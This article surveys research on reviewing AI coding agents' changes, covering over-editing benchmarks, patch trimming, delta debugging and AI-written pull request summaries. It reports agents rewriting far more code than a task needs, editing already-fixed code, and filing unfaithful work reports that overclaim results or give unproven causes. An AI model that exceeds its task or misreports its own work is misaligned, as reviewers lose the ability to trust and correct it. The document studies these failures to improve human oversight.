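# Reviewing AI-written changes through summaries, tests, smaller diffs and work reports

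## What a reviewer has to read, and how it can be shortened

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. The author is now often a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and delivers a change with little supervision. Agents can write changes faster than people can read them. Four methods are commonly used to reduce the reading: the agent can make a smaller change, someone (usually the agent) can describe the change in prose, automated tests can stand in for reading the code, or the agent can provide a structured report of what it did and checked. The reviewer still reads all of the code before deciding on it only when the first method is used.

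Reviewers have long found faults mainly by reading. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, with fixed roles, checklists and face-to-face meetings, through patches that programmers posted to mailing lists, to the web-based workflow that GitHub, a code-hosting service, popularised after its launch in 2008. Review lost most of its formal procedure over those decades. The paper recounts an early study by Votta, which found that inspectors spotted most defects while preparing alone, before the meeting. Teams could therefore drop the meeting and still find most defects, but cutting the reading is a bigger step.

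### One change, from request to merge

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) took a short, working Python function and planted an off-by-one error in it, so that a boundary was one position off. Changing one line repairs the function. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also repaired it, but deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines validate the inputs, convert number types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both repairs pass the same five tests.

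Suppose the function belongs to a working project. A developer notices wrong results, writes a short note describing the problem (an "issue") and assigns it to an agent. GitHub says that its Copilot coding agent then plans the work, opens a pull request and writes the code, and that a person reviews the output before accepting it.

An agent's transcript is the full record of its messages, commands and command results during a task. Even for a one-line bug, the transcript can be far longer than the fix, because it includes the contents of the files the agent opened and the output of the commands it ran. GitHub's *Coding agent* documentation directs users to session logs, its version of a transcript, to track the agent's progress. But live monitoring seems to be uncommon. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely followed their agents in real time and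 instead reviewed the output afterwards.

That review usually starts from the diff, the list of lines added, removed or altered between two versions of a set of files. The diff for the one-line repair has two entries, the old line removed and the new line added, while the diff for GPT-5.4's repair has 65. The diff is part of a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that someone accepts ("merges") or rejects. The pull request also has a description, which normally contains a change summary that explains in prose what the diff does and why.

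Many projects require a pull request to pass the test suite before a person reviews it. A test suite is a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results automatically. Here the suite has five tests, and all of them pass. The agent finishes with a work report, its own account of what it did, checked and achieved. In this report, the agent says that it found the boundary error, corrected it and ran the tests successfully. A work report covers more than a change summary because it describes events, such as which command ran on which version of the code, as well as the resulting code. The reviewer then asks for revisions, rejects the change or merges it.

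### What the reviewer has to decide

Before merging, the reviewer needs to know whether the change does what the developer asked, whether it does anything else that matters, and whether the team will be able to maintain it. Published guidance recommends similar checks. *What to look for in a code review*, from Google's public engineering guide, asks reviewers to consider whether a change does what its developer intended and whether it belongs in the codebase. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* tells reviewers to check for correct logic, correct tests and a readable, maintainable design, and to "read every line changed".

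This is quick for the one-line repair. For the 65-line diff, the first question is barely harder, since the tests pass, but the second takes most of the effort. The reviewer has to check whether another part of the program relies on a missing value causing an error, which the new masking would suppress, and whether any caller expects the curve to keep its original number of points. Even if neither is a problem, the team has 60 more lines that somebody will have to understand the next time the function breaks. Zhu and colleagues use the term "over-editing" for changing more code than the task requires, even when the result is correct. It is hard to catch automatically because an oversized repair can still pass every test.

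*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) includes knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership of the code among the goals of code review. A reviewer who reads less of the code will probably also know less of it, and counting missed bugs would not measure that loss of knowledge.

### Why the amount of reading matters

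Reading load is the amount of text a reviewer has to read before deciding on a change. If reading time rises with the length of the agent's output, longer tasks take more human time, even when little of that time is spent writing. A developer can run several agents at once but can read only one diff at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about whole organisations, where a fleet of agents can produce more patches without increasing the capacity to review them.

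The reviewing load appears to be growing already. In Newman and colleagues' survey at a large software company, 60% of respondents said they encountered oversized changes more often since AI-assisted authoring arrived, while 13% said less often. Reviews may also be taking more rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. It also cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

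That last finding fits a prediction in *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper advocating that agents take over inspection. It predicts that as the queue grows, time pressure will turn human review into a formality. The prediction is worth taking seriously even if one rejects the paper's remedy. Without a short account, reviewers will often skim the changes or approve them unread instead of reading everything carefully.

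If a work report is always one page long, the reviewer's work could stay roughly constant whether the agent worked for ten minutes or two days. That depends on what happens to the checking that the report replaces. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that reducing supervision moves the work of verification elsewhere, because someone still has to validate the result and repair any unintended effects. It also warns that a concise result can hide the point where the decisive action occurred.

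### Shortening with and without loss

Shortening can be lossless or lossy, and the two carry very different risks.

Removing edits that the task did not need shortens the review without hiding any of the change. If the agent submits the one-line repair instead of the 65-line one, the reviewer reads much less and has nothing to take on trust. Deciding which edits are needless takes some judgement. If the developer had wanted the input validation, cutting it would have removed part of the work.

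Reviewing a change through a description or test results instead of reading it is lossy, because two different changes can produce the same short account. A reviewer who has only that account cannot tell them apart. In the example, the one-line repair and the 65-line repair both give the result "Five tests passed", and "Fixes an off-by-one error" is true of both. The unread lines still go into the project, along with any faults in them.

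A summary or report is faithful when the diff or the transcript supports all of its claims, but it can still be incomplete. "Fixes an off-by-one error" is a faithful summary of GPT-5.4's repair, although it leaves out nearly everything a reviewer would want to ask about. Checking for faithfulness catches false statements, but finding omissions takes a separate comparison with the diff.

Applied to GPT-5.4's repair, the four methods would put quite different things before the reviewer:

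- **A smaller diff** would show two lines, the old boundary and the new one. The reviewer would read the whole change, and the extra validation and resampling would never enter the project.
- **A change summary** might read: "Corrects an off-by-one error and adds input validation." The reviewer would learn that the new checks exist, but not what they do to a missing value.
- **The test suite** would show five passes. The reviewer would know that the function gives the expected results on the inputs in those tests, and would know nothing about its size or its behaviour on other inputs.
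- **A work report** would give the cause that the agent found, the lines that it changed, and the test command with its output. The reviewer could check the claim about the tests, but would still know the 60 new lines only from the agent's description.

### Who produced the short account, and what would reveal an error in it?

A change summary leaves out detail, and the agent that made the change usually writes it. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) announced that the agent would revise its own title and description as it responds to feedback. This keeps the summary current, but if the agent has misunderstood its own change, the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the text a reviewer uses to judge it. Although *The End of Code Review* is optimistic about agents, it still calls for an independent agent to do the reviewing.

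An agent can make this kind of error even when it has done the work it reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to set up the tables and reported that this ensured they would exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent re-examined its setup routine and found that it discarded every piece of database code it received, because each piece began with a comment. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can also report unfinished work accurately.

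A plainer failure is overclaiming, which means reporting work or results when the agent's own transcript shows otherwise. In the running example, the agent would be overclaiming if it reported that five tests passed without running them during the session.

The evidence a reviewer needs to catch an error depends on the kind of claim. The diff is enough to refute a false statement about which lines changed. It doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests, so the reviewer has to check the transcript or run them again. In the database case, the edit looked like a plausible fix, and the user found the fault by trying the program.

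Tests need checking too, because a weak suite can pass even when the code is wrong. One way to check a suite is to plant faults deliberately and measure the share it detects, which is called its mutation score. The off-by-one error in the example is a planted fault, and the tests detect it because Zhu and colleagues kept only faults that made a test fail. Tests that the project's developers wrote before the agent started are better evidence than tests that the agent wrote alongside its own code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes tests in general as proxies for correctness that may not suit the task or the expertise of the person checking.

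Giving the reviewer the whole transcript brings back the reading load, and people are not especially good at reading transcripts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested how people verify the work of an agent that operates a computer, and participants missed small but consequential errors when they had a verbose display of its steps. The more practical standard in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is that whatever the reviewer sees should make claims of correctness easy to challenge. "All tests pass" is hard to challenge if the reviewer must first work out which tests the agent meant and how to run them. If the exact command is beside the claim, the reviewer can run it again.

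## Making the diff smaller

A coding agent can shorten a review by changing only the code that the task requires. Agents often rewrite other code too, even when only one line is wrong. After the agent finishes, another tool can trim an oversized change, or someone can split it into several pull requests, but both can damage the change in ways that the tests miss.

### Measuring over-editing against a known fix

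Measuring over-editing requires knowing how small the change could have been, which nobody knows for most real bugs. Zhu and colleagues therefore planted one or two small faults in the reference solution to each of 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with solutions and tests. Reversing the faults restores the original program, so the researchers knew how large the repair had to be.

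The faults resemble ordinary programming mistakes. One kind changes range(n), which runs a loop n times, to range(n + 1), which runs it one time too many. Other kinds replace "less than" with "less than or equal to", reverse a sort order or replace a mean with a median. Half of the repairs change a single token (one name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none changes more than two lines. The functions average about ten executable lines.

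The main measure is based on Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one program into another. Zhu and colleagues divide this by the token count of the longer program, so identical programs score 0 and completely different ones score 1. They ignore comments and formatting. The excess distance of a repair is then:

excess distance = distance(faulty program, model's repair) − distance(faulty program, known repair)

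Suppose the faulty function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, a distance of 0.01. A model makes the same replacement but also inserts 50 tokens of input checking. Its 150-token version is 51 edits from the faulty one, a distance of 0.34, so the excess is 0.33. If the model had inserted 100 tokens, the excess would have been about 0.50. Doubling the inserted code therefore raises the excess by only half, so large values understate how much more there is to read.

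The researchers also measured added cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branches, loops and nesting. A short edit can make a function much harder to follow, and a count of changed tokens would not show that.

To check whether these scores match what reviewers prefer, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the lower excess distance 94.8% of the time. Added complexity matched their choice 72.7% of the time. The developers were acquaintances of the researchers and judged short functions, so the comparison shows that excess distance ranks repairs sensibly, but not how much reviewing time a given score adds. In another check, an annotator read 100 passing repairs with high scores and found needless edits in 79. Another 17 were legitimate alternative fixes,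 and four were unclear.

### How much the models rewrote

Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models the off-by-one example from the previous section, five times each. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, the median number of inserted lines per repair ranged from two to 60. Every model received the same function and the same request, so the difference came from the models.

Results on the full set of 400 problems vary almost as widely. The table gives the share of problems each model repaired and its average excess distance, first with a plain request to fix the function and then with an added instruction to preserve the original code. All the models ran with reasoning enabled, and the distances cover only repairs that passed.

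| Model | Repaired, plain request | Excess distance | Repaired, told to preserve | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
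| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

GPT-5.5 repaired more problems than DeepSeek V3.2 but also rewrote more code, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee small diffs. The two Claude Opus models repaired the most problems and rewrote the least code, which suggests that a model can keep its changes small without sacrificing correctness.

Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the same model with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning didn't reliably help, since its effect differed from one model to the next. Larger models weren't consistently better either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, excess distance rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

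The surplus code often has a recognisable purpose. GPT-5.5 sorted 530 heavily over-edited repairs from five models into categories, and a repair could belong to several. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing solution. About 35% changed the function's return value or side effects, which is the most serious kind of change for a reviewer. In one case, the original function wrote processor measurements to a file, one record per line, but GPT-5.5's repair wrote them as a single array. The tests passed, but a program that reads the file line by line could stop working. The 35% figure is rough because the five models that checked the labels agreed only moderately on this category. Still, cases like this one show that a reviewer can't safely skip the surplus lines just because the tests pass.

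### Asking or training for smaller changes

The easiest way to get a smaller diff is to ask for one. In the experiment, the plain request ended "Fix and complete my function", and the alternative added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The added clause reduced excess distance in all 50 model settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131, and the average success rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 nearly halved its excess, but it still rewrote about twice as much as Claude Opus 4.7 did without the instruction.

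Stricter wording can shrink the diff further. The researchers tried several wordings on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model with an excess distance of 0.123 under the plain request. A three-line limit cut this to 0.024 and barely changed the success rate (79.3%, compared with 79.0%). Telling the model to locate the bug before fixing it gave an excess of 0.050 and the highest success rate, 81.3%.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark*, by Zhu, Chai and colleagues, reports less encouraging results. The researchers also planted bugs in working programs, then measured what share of a model's edits were needed to fix the bugs. Leading models passed more than 76% of the tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when the models were asked to make minimal changes.

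Results are similar for whole projects. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 automated repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from Python projects, each with the developers' own patch and tests. It measured patch size by counting added and deleted lines. Systems whose prompts explicitly asked for minimal changes produced patches that were on average 209% larger than the developers', compared with 191% for systems without that instruction.

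This doesn't show that the instruction is useless. The 28 systems differ in many other ways, and some builders may have added the instruction because their agents were already changing too much. Luo and colleagues describe the result as an association. Zhu, Lim and Kan changed only one clause, which is much better evidence of its effect, but they tested it on ten-line functions. The instruction is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but it probably won't bring an agent's patches down to the size a developer would write.

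Training can make a model prefer small edits, so that users don't have to ask for them. Zhu, Lim and Kan trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programs with planted faults and then tested it on 20 unseen kinds of fault. Training it to imitate the known repairs worked badly. The model repaired 93.2% of programs with familiar faults but only 45.8% with unfamiliar ones, and its score on a general coding benchmark fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

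Reinforcement learning worked better. The model attempted each repair 16 times and received a reward of 0.1 minus the excess distance for a repair that passed, or −0.2 for one that failed. After training, it repaired 78.2% of programs with unfamiliar faults at an excess of 0.050, and its general coding score held steady. However, this reward scores a working repair with an excess above 0.3 lower than a broken one, which few users would want. On real bugs in Java programs, the training cut the average edit from 51.9 tokens to 35.3 and left the success rate about the same, at only about 7%.

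Several other groups are training models to make smaller repairs, including Yang, Cai and colleagues (*PAFT*, 2026) and Ke, Zhang and colleagues (*QiMeng-PRepair*). Luo and colleagues tried the PRepair method on SWE-bench Verified, and it resolved between 49 and 102 fewer of the 500 issues than the four larger systems they compared it with. Part of that gap probably comes from the model's size, because PRepair had to write each patch itself. The result still suggests that success on short functions may not carry over to whole projects.

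### When the right diff is empty

Sometimes the smallest correct change is no change, because another developer has already fixed the reported bug. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports. The paper's benchmark, FixedBench, takes 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, applies the developers' fix, and then gives the agent the old report. The agent could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty, but any other edit counted as a failure.

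The researchers tested five models in the command-line tools that developers use to run them. The agents changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they had the project's history, in which the latest entry was the fix. More reasoning made no significant difference. The instructions mattered far more, as the share of tasks in which each agent correctly left the code alone shows:

| Instruction to the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
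|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Sonnet often edited the code even after recognising that someone had already fixed the bug. Gloaguen and colleagues examined its transcripts, using GPT-5.4 to classify its behaviour. Two of the instructions told Sonnet to reproduce the bug first, and one of these also said that making no changes was acceptable. Sonnet recognised the existing fix in about 80% of runs under each instruction, but it left the code alone much more often when told that making no changes was acceptable.

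The unnecessary edits would be hard to review. Among the runs where Sonnet was given only the bug report and edited the code needlessly, it fixed a problem similar to the reported one in 87.1% and made an edit that didn't change the program's behaviour in 47.1%. A reviewer would see a real bug report beside a plausible patch, and would have to run the old code to discover that the patch was unnecessary.

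Telling agents that they may leave the code unchanged can make them more likely to do so wrongly when an earlier fix was incomplete. Gloaguen and colleagues set up 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already tried and failed to fix the bug, so the agent needed to edit the code. Given only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 77.3%. With permission to make no changes, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The share of bugs they fixed fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini. Those drops are within the margin of error, partly because the agents fixed so few bugs even without the permission. The permission didn't reduce their success on ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix.

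A smaller diff normally leaves the reviewer less to take on trust, but an empty one comes with a claim that the bug no longer exists, and the reviewer has only the work report as evidence. If the claim is wrong, the team may close the bug report while the bug is still there. For a project with many outdated bug reports, the instruction will save a lot of pointless reviewing. Where half-finished fixes are common, someone should rerun the agent's attempt to reproduce the bug before closing any bug report.

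### Trimming a patch with another model

If an agent writes a large patch despite its instructions, a second tool can try to shorten it before anyone reads it. Luo and colleagues argue for this because the most capable systems tend to write the largest patches. In their survey of 28 systems, the 12 that resolved the most issues wrote larger patches than the 12 that resolved the fewest. All 28 changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed 122% more. Systems that revised their patches repeatedly exceeded the developers' size by 406%, compared with 96% for those that didn't.

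Some of this surplus is easy to recognise. In the worst case, an agent changed more than 150 times as many lines as the developers did, and 320 of its 341 successful patches contained edits to tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. An agent could delete temporary scripts when it finished. Other surplus code is part of the repair itself, and removing it requires some understanding of what the repair does.

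Luo and colleagues built RECAP, a tool that shortens agents' patches. It gives the bug report, the relevant code and the agent's patch to Qwen-3.5-27B, a fairly small model that they trained to return a shorter patch. They made much of the training data by having GPT-5.2 bloat compact patches written by developers, so they already had a good shorter version of each one. They also included some patches with nothing to remove, to teach the model when to leave a patch alone.

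RECAP is more flexible than a tool that only removes lines because it can also rewrite code. In one example, an agent had handled four connection settings with four nearly identical blocks, and RECAP replaced them with a single equivalent loop. However, the reviewer may then be reading new code that the original agent never tested.

The researchers applied RECAP to every patch from four repair systems. The sizes below are the number of changed lines relative to the developers' patches, and the last four columns show the number of issues out of 500.

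| Repair system | Size before | Size after | Resolved before | Fixes broken | Failures repaired | Resolved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | +18% | −10% | 254 | 27 | 31 | 258 |
| SWE-agent | +691% | +25% | 333 | 19 | 43 | 357 |
| Moatless | +133% | +5% | 354 | 28 | 24 | 350 |
| OpenHands | +127% | −3% | 359 | 19 | 23 | 363 |

On average, RECAP cut the surplus from 242% to 4%, and the total number of resolved issues rose slightly. When the researchers instead asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to shorten the same patches, each system lost between 29 and 44 resolved issues. An early version of RECAP's model, trained only to imitate concise patches, shortened them aggressively but resolved an average of 276 issues, compared with 325 before any trimming. Further training, which contrasted good short patches with the model's own poor ones, raised the average to 332.

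RECAP raised the total number of working patches by repairing 121 that had failed, but it also broke 93 of the 1,300 that had worked, or about 7%. A team that trims a working patch therefore risks breaking it, which a reviewer could miss by looking only at the total. Luo and colleagues also had a language model decide which patches were safe to trim, but this only reduced the number of broken fixes from 93 to 74.

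Running the tests again after trimming is a better safeguard. In its most cautious mode, RECAP keeps the trimmed patch only if it passes the tests and otherwise returns the original. No working patch broke in this mode, and each system gained between 23 and 42 resolved issues. But the same benchmark tests were used to choose the patch and to judge whether it resolved the issue, so a working patch could not have been counted as broken. The developers' tests for each bug were also available, whereas a team dealing with a new bug report may not have any tests for it yet.

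When RECAP trimmed every patch, the trimmed patches added about 40% less net code (lines added minus lines deleted) than the developers' patches. The developers may have written more than they needed to. They may also have handled cases that the tests don't cover, and the benchmark wouldn't penalize RECAP for removing code that handles those cases.

### Trimming by deletion alone

Delta debugging, a much older method, shortens a patch without writing any new code. It repeatedly removes part of something and checks whether what remains still has the property of interest. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) credits Zeller and Hildebrandt with its first algorithm, ddmin, which they published in 2002. Programmers mostly use delta debugging to shorten an input that crashes a program. *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications*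 (2022) describes an earlier use that is closer to code review, in which delta debugging takes a working version of a program and a later version that fails, and finds a small set of changes responsible for the failure.

The algorithm can also trim patches if it looks for a small set of changes that lets the required tests pass, rather than one that makes a test fail. Someone has to choose those tests beforehand and keep them out of the patch, or the algorithm could delete them. At least one test should fail on the old code, because if they all pass without the patch, the algorithm would delete the entire patch. They would all pass if the bug had already been fixed, as in FixedBench, or if no test covered it.

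In a simplified form, the procedure is:

1. Treat the patch as a list of separate edits, and divide the list into two chunks.
2. Remove one chunk, apply the remaining edits to the old code and run the tests. If they fail or the program won't run, put the chunk back and try removing the next one.
3. If the tests pass, keep the smaller patch. Reduce the number of chunks by one, but never below two, and return to step 2.
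4. If no chunk can go, double the number of chunks, up to one per edit, and return to step 2. Stop when every chunk is a single edit and removing any of them makes a test fail.

For example, a patch might have eight edits, of which only edits 3 and 6 are needed. The tests pass whenever those two are present, with or without any of the other six.

| Edits in the patch | Chunks | Result of removing chunks | Test runs |
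|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1–4, 5–8 | Tests fail without either chunk | 2 |
| 1 to 8 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | Tests pass without 1–2 | 1 |
| 3 to 8 | 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | Tests fail without 3–4 or 5–6, pass without 7–8 | 3 |
| 3 to 6 | 3–4, 5–6 | Tests fail without either chunk | 2 |
| 3 to 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Tests fail without 3, pass without 4 | 2 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 | Tests fail without 3, pass without 5 | 2 |
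| 3, 6 | 3, 6 | Tests fail without either edit | 2 |

After 14 test runs, the reviewer has two edits to read instead of eight. Removing edits one at a time would have taken ten runs, including a final check of the remaining two. Removing edits in chunks saves test runs in longer patches where most of the edits are unnecessary, because a single run can then eliminate dozens of them.

Ddmin can still take a long time. In the worst case, according to the 2022 toolkit paper, it needs n² + 3n test runs for n items. If each changed line in GPT-5.4's 65-line repair counted as an edit, that would be 4,420 runs, or more than 12 hours at ten seconds each. Typical cases need far fewer, but Luo and colleagues consider the repeated runs too resource-intensive for large-scale use and trained RECAP partly to avoid them. Newer versions of the algorithm try to choose better chunks. *WDD* (2024) accounts for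 each item's size, since equal numbers of items can contain very different amounts of text. *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to propose the reductions.

The result is only locally minimal, which means that no single remaining edit can be removed, but a smaller patch may still exist. Suppose edit 4 renames a function and edit 5 updates the only place that calls it. The program works with both edits or neither, but breaks with only one. The algorithm now stops with edits 3, 4, 5 and 6 left. It can't remove 4 or 5 alone, and it never tries removing both together because they fall in different chunks, each alongside an edit that the fix needs. Guaranteeing the smallest patch could mean testing all 256 combinations of the eight edits.

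Worse, the algorithm deletes every useful edit that no test covers. Suppose edit 7 fixes the reported bug by rejecting negative numbers, but all the tests use positive ones. The tests pass without edit 7, so the algorithm removes it. It removes comments, documentation and log messages for the same reason. *SEDCoT* (2026) describes a related weakness in delta debugging's usual role, which is shrinking inputs that make a program fail. If the inputs "abc" and "ab" both crash a program, delta debugging keeps the shorter one without checking whether the crashes have the same cause.

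The reviewer reads the whole final patch but may not know that this kind of trimming removed a requested check. It would be safer to list the removed edits separately. Each is either unnecessary or untested, and a developer who sees "reject negative numbers" on the list can restore that check and write the missing test.

### Splitting a large change

When a large change contains nothing to trim, a team can still divide it into separate pull requests, each with its own purpose, or into a stack, where each pull request builds on the one before. GPT-5.4's repair could become one pull request for the one-line fix and a second for the input validation. The reviewer could then merge the fix immediately and decide later whether to add the validation.

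Splitting a change into smaller pull requests shortens each review but doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read. Six pull requests of 100 lines contain as much code as one of 600, and the reviewer also has six descriptions to read. Very small pull requests can also be hard to judge. *Minimal but Complete*, a guide for programmers, warns that they can leave reviewers with "an unexplained half-step". It recommends that each change have one purpose and include the code, tests and documentation needed to understand it.

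Automatic splitting can also separate a fix from code it depends on. Luo and colleagues used Atomizer, a tool for separating mixed changes by purpose, to extract the bug fix from each agent's patch. The number of resolved issues fell from 359 to 164 for OpenHands and from 333 to 116 for SWE-agent, because the extracted fix often lacked something it needed. Running the tests on each part separately would catch many of these failures.

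When a team splits up a change, tests on the separate parts are less likely to catch faults in how they interact. Suppose one pull request makes a function skip missing values, and another, written against the old version, matches the function's results to a list of dates by position. Each looks correct on its own, but once the team merges both, every result after a missing value lines up with the wrong date. A reviewer who read both changes together would be more likely to notice the problem, especially compared with different people reviewing them a week apart.

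## AI-written summaries of a change

A change can be long even when it can't sensibly be made smaller. A summary lets the reviewer start with a few sentences, which an AI model can write in seconds. The summary's value depends on what the model leaves out and whether the reviewer would notice.

### From the diff to the summary

A summarising model needs at least the diff. GitLab, a code-hosting service, sends its model the differences between the proposed code and the version it would be merged into. GitHub's Copilot summary feature scans the pull request and returns a prose overview and a bulleted list of changes with the files they affect. A coding agent that describes its own pull request has more information than the diff. GitHub's agent starts from an issue or a chat, so it also has the request and its own transcript.

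The model then has to choose what to include. Many lines in a diff follow from other lines. If a developer renames a variable that appears in 12 places, "Renames rate to tax_rate throughout" fully describes all 12 edits. But if one of those edits also changes the tax rate itself, the same summary would leave that out.

A diff shows what changed but seldom why. If a diff raises a time limit from 10 seconds to 30, a model can write "Raises the time limit to 30 seconds" from the diff alone. "Prevents failures on slow connections" would be a guess, because the developer may have wanted to allow for larger files or stop an unreliable test from failing. Names, comments and tests in the diff can hint at the reason. If the model is also given the issue, it can repeat the reason stated there, but the text still won't show whether 30 seconds is long enough.

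Developers' corrections to AI-written descriptions often concern this kind of guess. *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) studied an early version of GitHub's tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. A developer typed a marker into the description, and the tool replaced it with a summary, a list of changes with links to the code, or a poem. The researchers examined 311 pull requests in which people had edited the result. Of the additions the researchers coded, 12.8% gave the purpose of the change and 22.7% were links to related issues, pull requests or documentation.

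One developer deleted a summary's claim that making some log messages less prominent had improved a program's readability and performance. Another changed "unused methods" to "duplicate method definitions". The diff would show deleted methods in either case, and a reviewer would have to check the rest of the program to see whether anything used them. A third developer crossed out the whole summary and wrote "Nope, you didn't get it this time".

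### The authoring agent or a separate model

The agent that made a change can draw on the user's request, the commands it ran and the approaches it abandoned, so it can explain a puzzling line that someone unfamiliar with the task could not. But it can also describe an edit it planned but never made, or give a cause it never established. Of the unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues classified in agents' work reports, 7.4% were unsupported causal explanations.

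A separate model that sees only the diff can't confuse the agent's plan with the code. If the agent meant to add a test and forgot, the separate model is unlikely to say that one was added, but it also can't detect that the test is missing.

| What the reviewer wants to know | Authoring agent | Separate model with only the diff |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Can list the edits, but may include ones it only planned | Can list the edits from the diff |
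| Why it changed | Has the request, but may give an unproven cause | Has to infer the reason from names, comments and tests |
| Whether the tests ran | Has the record in its transcript | Can't tell |
| Whether part of the request is missing | Has the request to compare with | Can't tell |

A separate model that summarizes a change is not fully independent of the agent that made it, because the agent wrote much of what the model reads. For example, the agent might put the comment "reject negative amounts" above a check that rejects only zero. If the separate model relies on the comment, its summary will repeat the mistake, and the reviewer will have two accounts that agree but are both wrong. If the separate model is a copy of the one the agent runs on, both may also misread the code in the same way.

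It makes sense to use both the agent's summary and one from a separate model. The agent can give the reason for the change, and the separate model can list what the diff contains, which someone can then compare with the original request. Comparing the two accounts takes little effort, and a disagreement is a sign that a reviewer should open the diff. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the reviewer can skip it.

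### Whether summaries save time

Xiao and colleagues compared 18,256 pull requests containing Copilot-written text with 54,188 others from the same projects, all opened between March and August 2023. Maintainers merged 84% of those with Copilot's text and 71% of the others. After adjusting for 17 other characteristics, such as the size of the change and the author's experience, the researchers estimated that Copilot's text shortened the time from opening to closing by an average of 19.3 hours and multiplied the odds of a merge by 1.57.

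Those hours include much more than reading time. If a developer opens a pull request on Friday evening and a colleague approves it after two minutes on Monday morning, the study's measure is more than 60 hours. The median pull request in both groups had no reviewer comments, so a lot of the time was probably waiting. The medians are also closer together than the headline figure suggests, at 12.2 hours with Copilot's text and 16.1 without.

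With the tool, the median description was more than five times as long as in the comparison group, although the changes were about the same size (44 lines against 41). The researchers adjusted for description length, and in their model longer descriptions went with longer review times. Since the tool lengthens descriptions, this adjustment probably makes the saving look larger than a team would get by switching the tool on. Developers also chose when to use the tool, perhaps for changes they had already finished carefully, and the 17 characteristics can't rule that out.

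Collante, Abedu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* that pull requests whose participants used GPT models closed in a median of 9 hours, compared with 23 hours for others. They counted any use of GPT during the review. In a sample of 300 such pull requests, developers mostly used it to improve the code (60%) or fix bugs (26%), so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of AI-written summaries.

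*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) compared the descriptions five coding agents wrote for 33,596 pull requests. OpenAI's Codex used headings and lists most often. Its pull requests had the highest merge rate, 82.6%, and closed in a median of 0.02 hours, or just over a minute. GitHub Copilot wrote long descriptions with many code blocks. Its pull requests had a merge rate of 43.0% and closed in a median of 13 hours.

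Watanabe and colleagues associate structured descriptions with faster completion, but they acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the pattern. Codex also made smaller changes. Cursor, another agent, wrote mostly plain prose, yet its pull requests were the second fastest to close, at 0.9 hours. A minute is hardly long enough to read a description, let alone the diff, so many Codex users probably either looked at the work before the pull request existed or merged it without looking.

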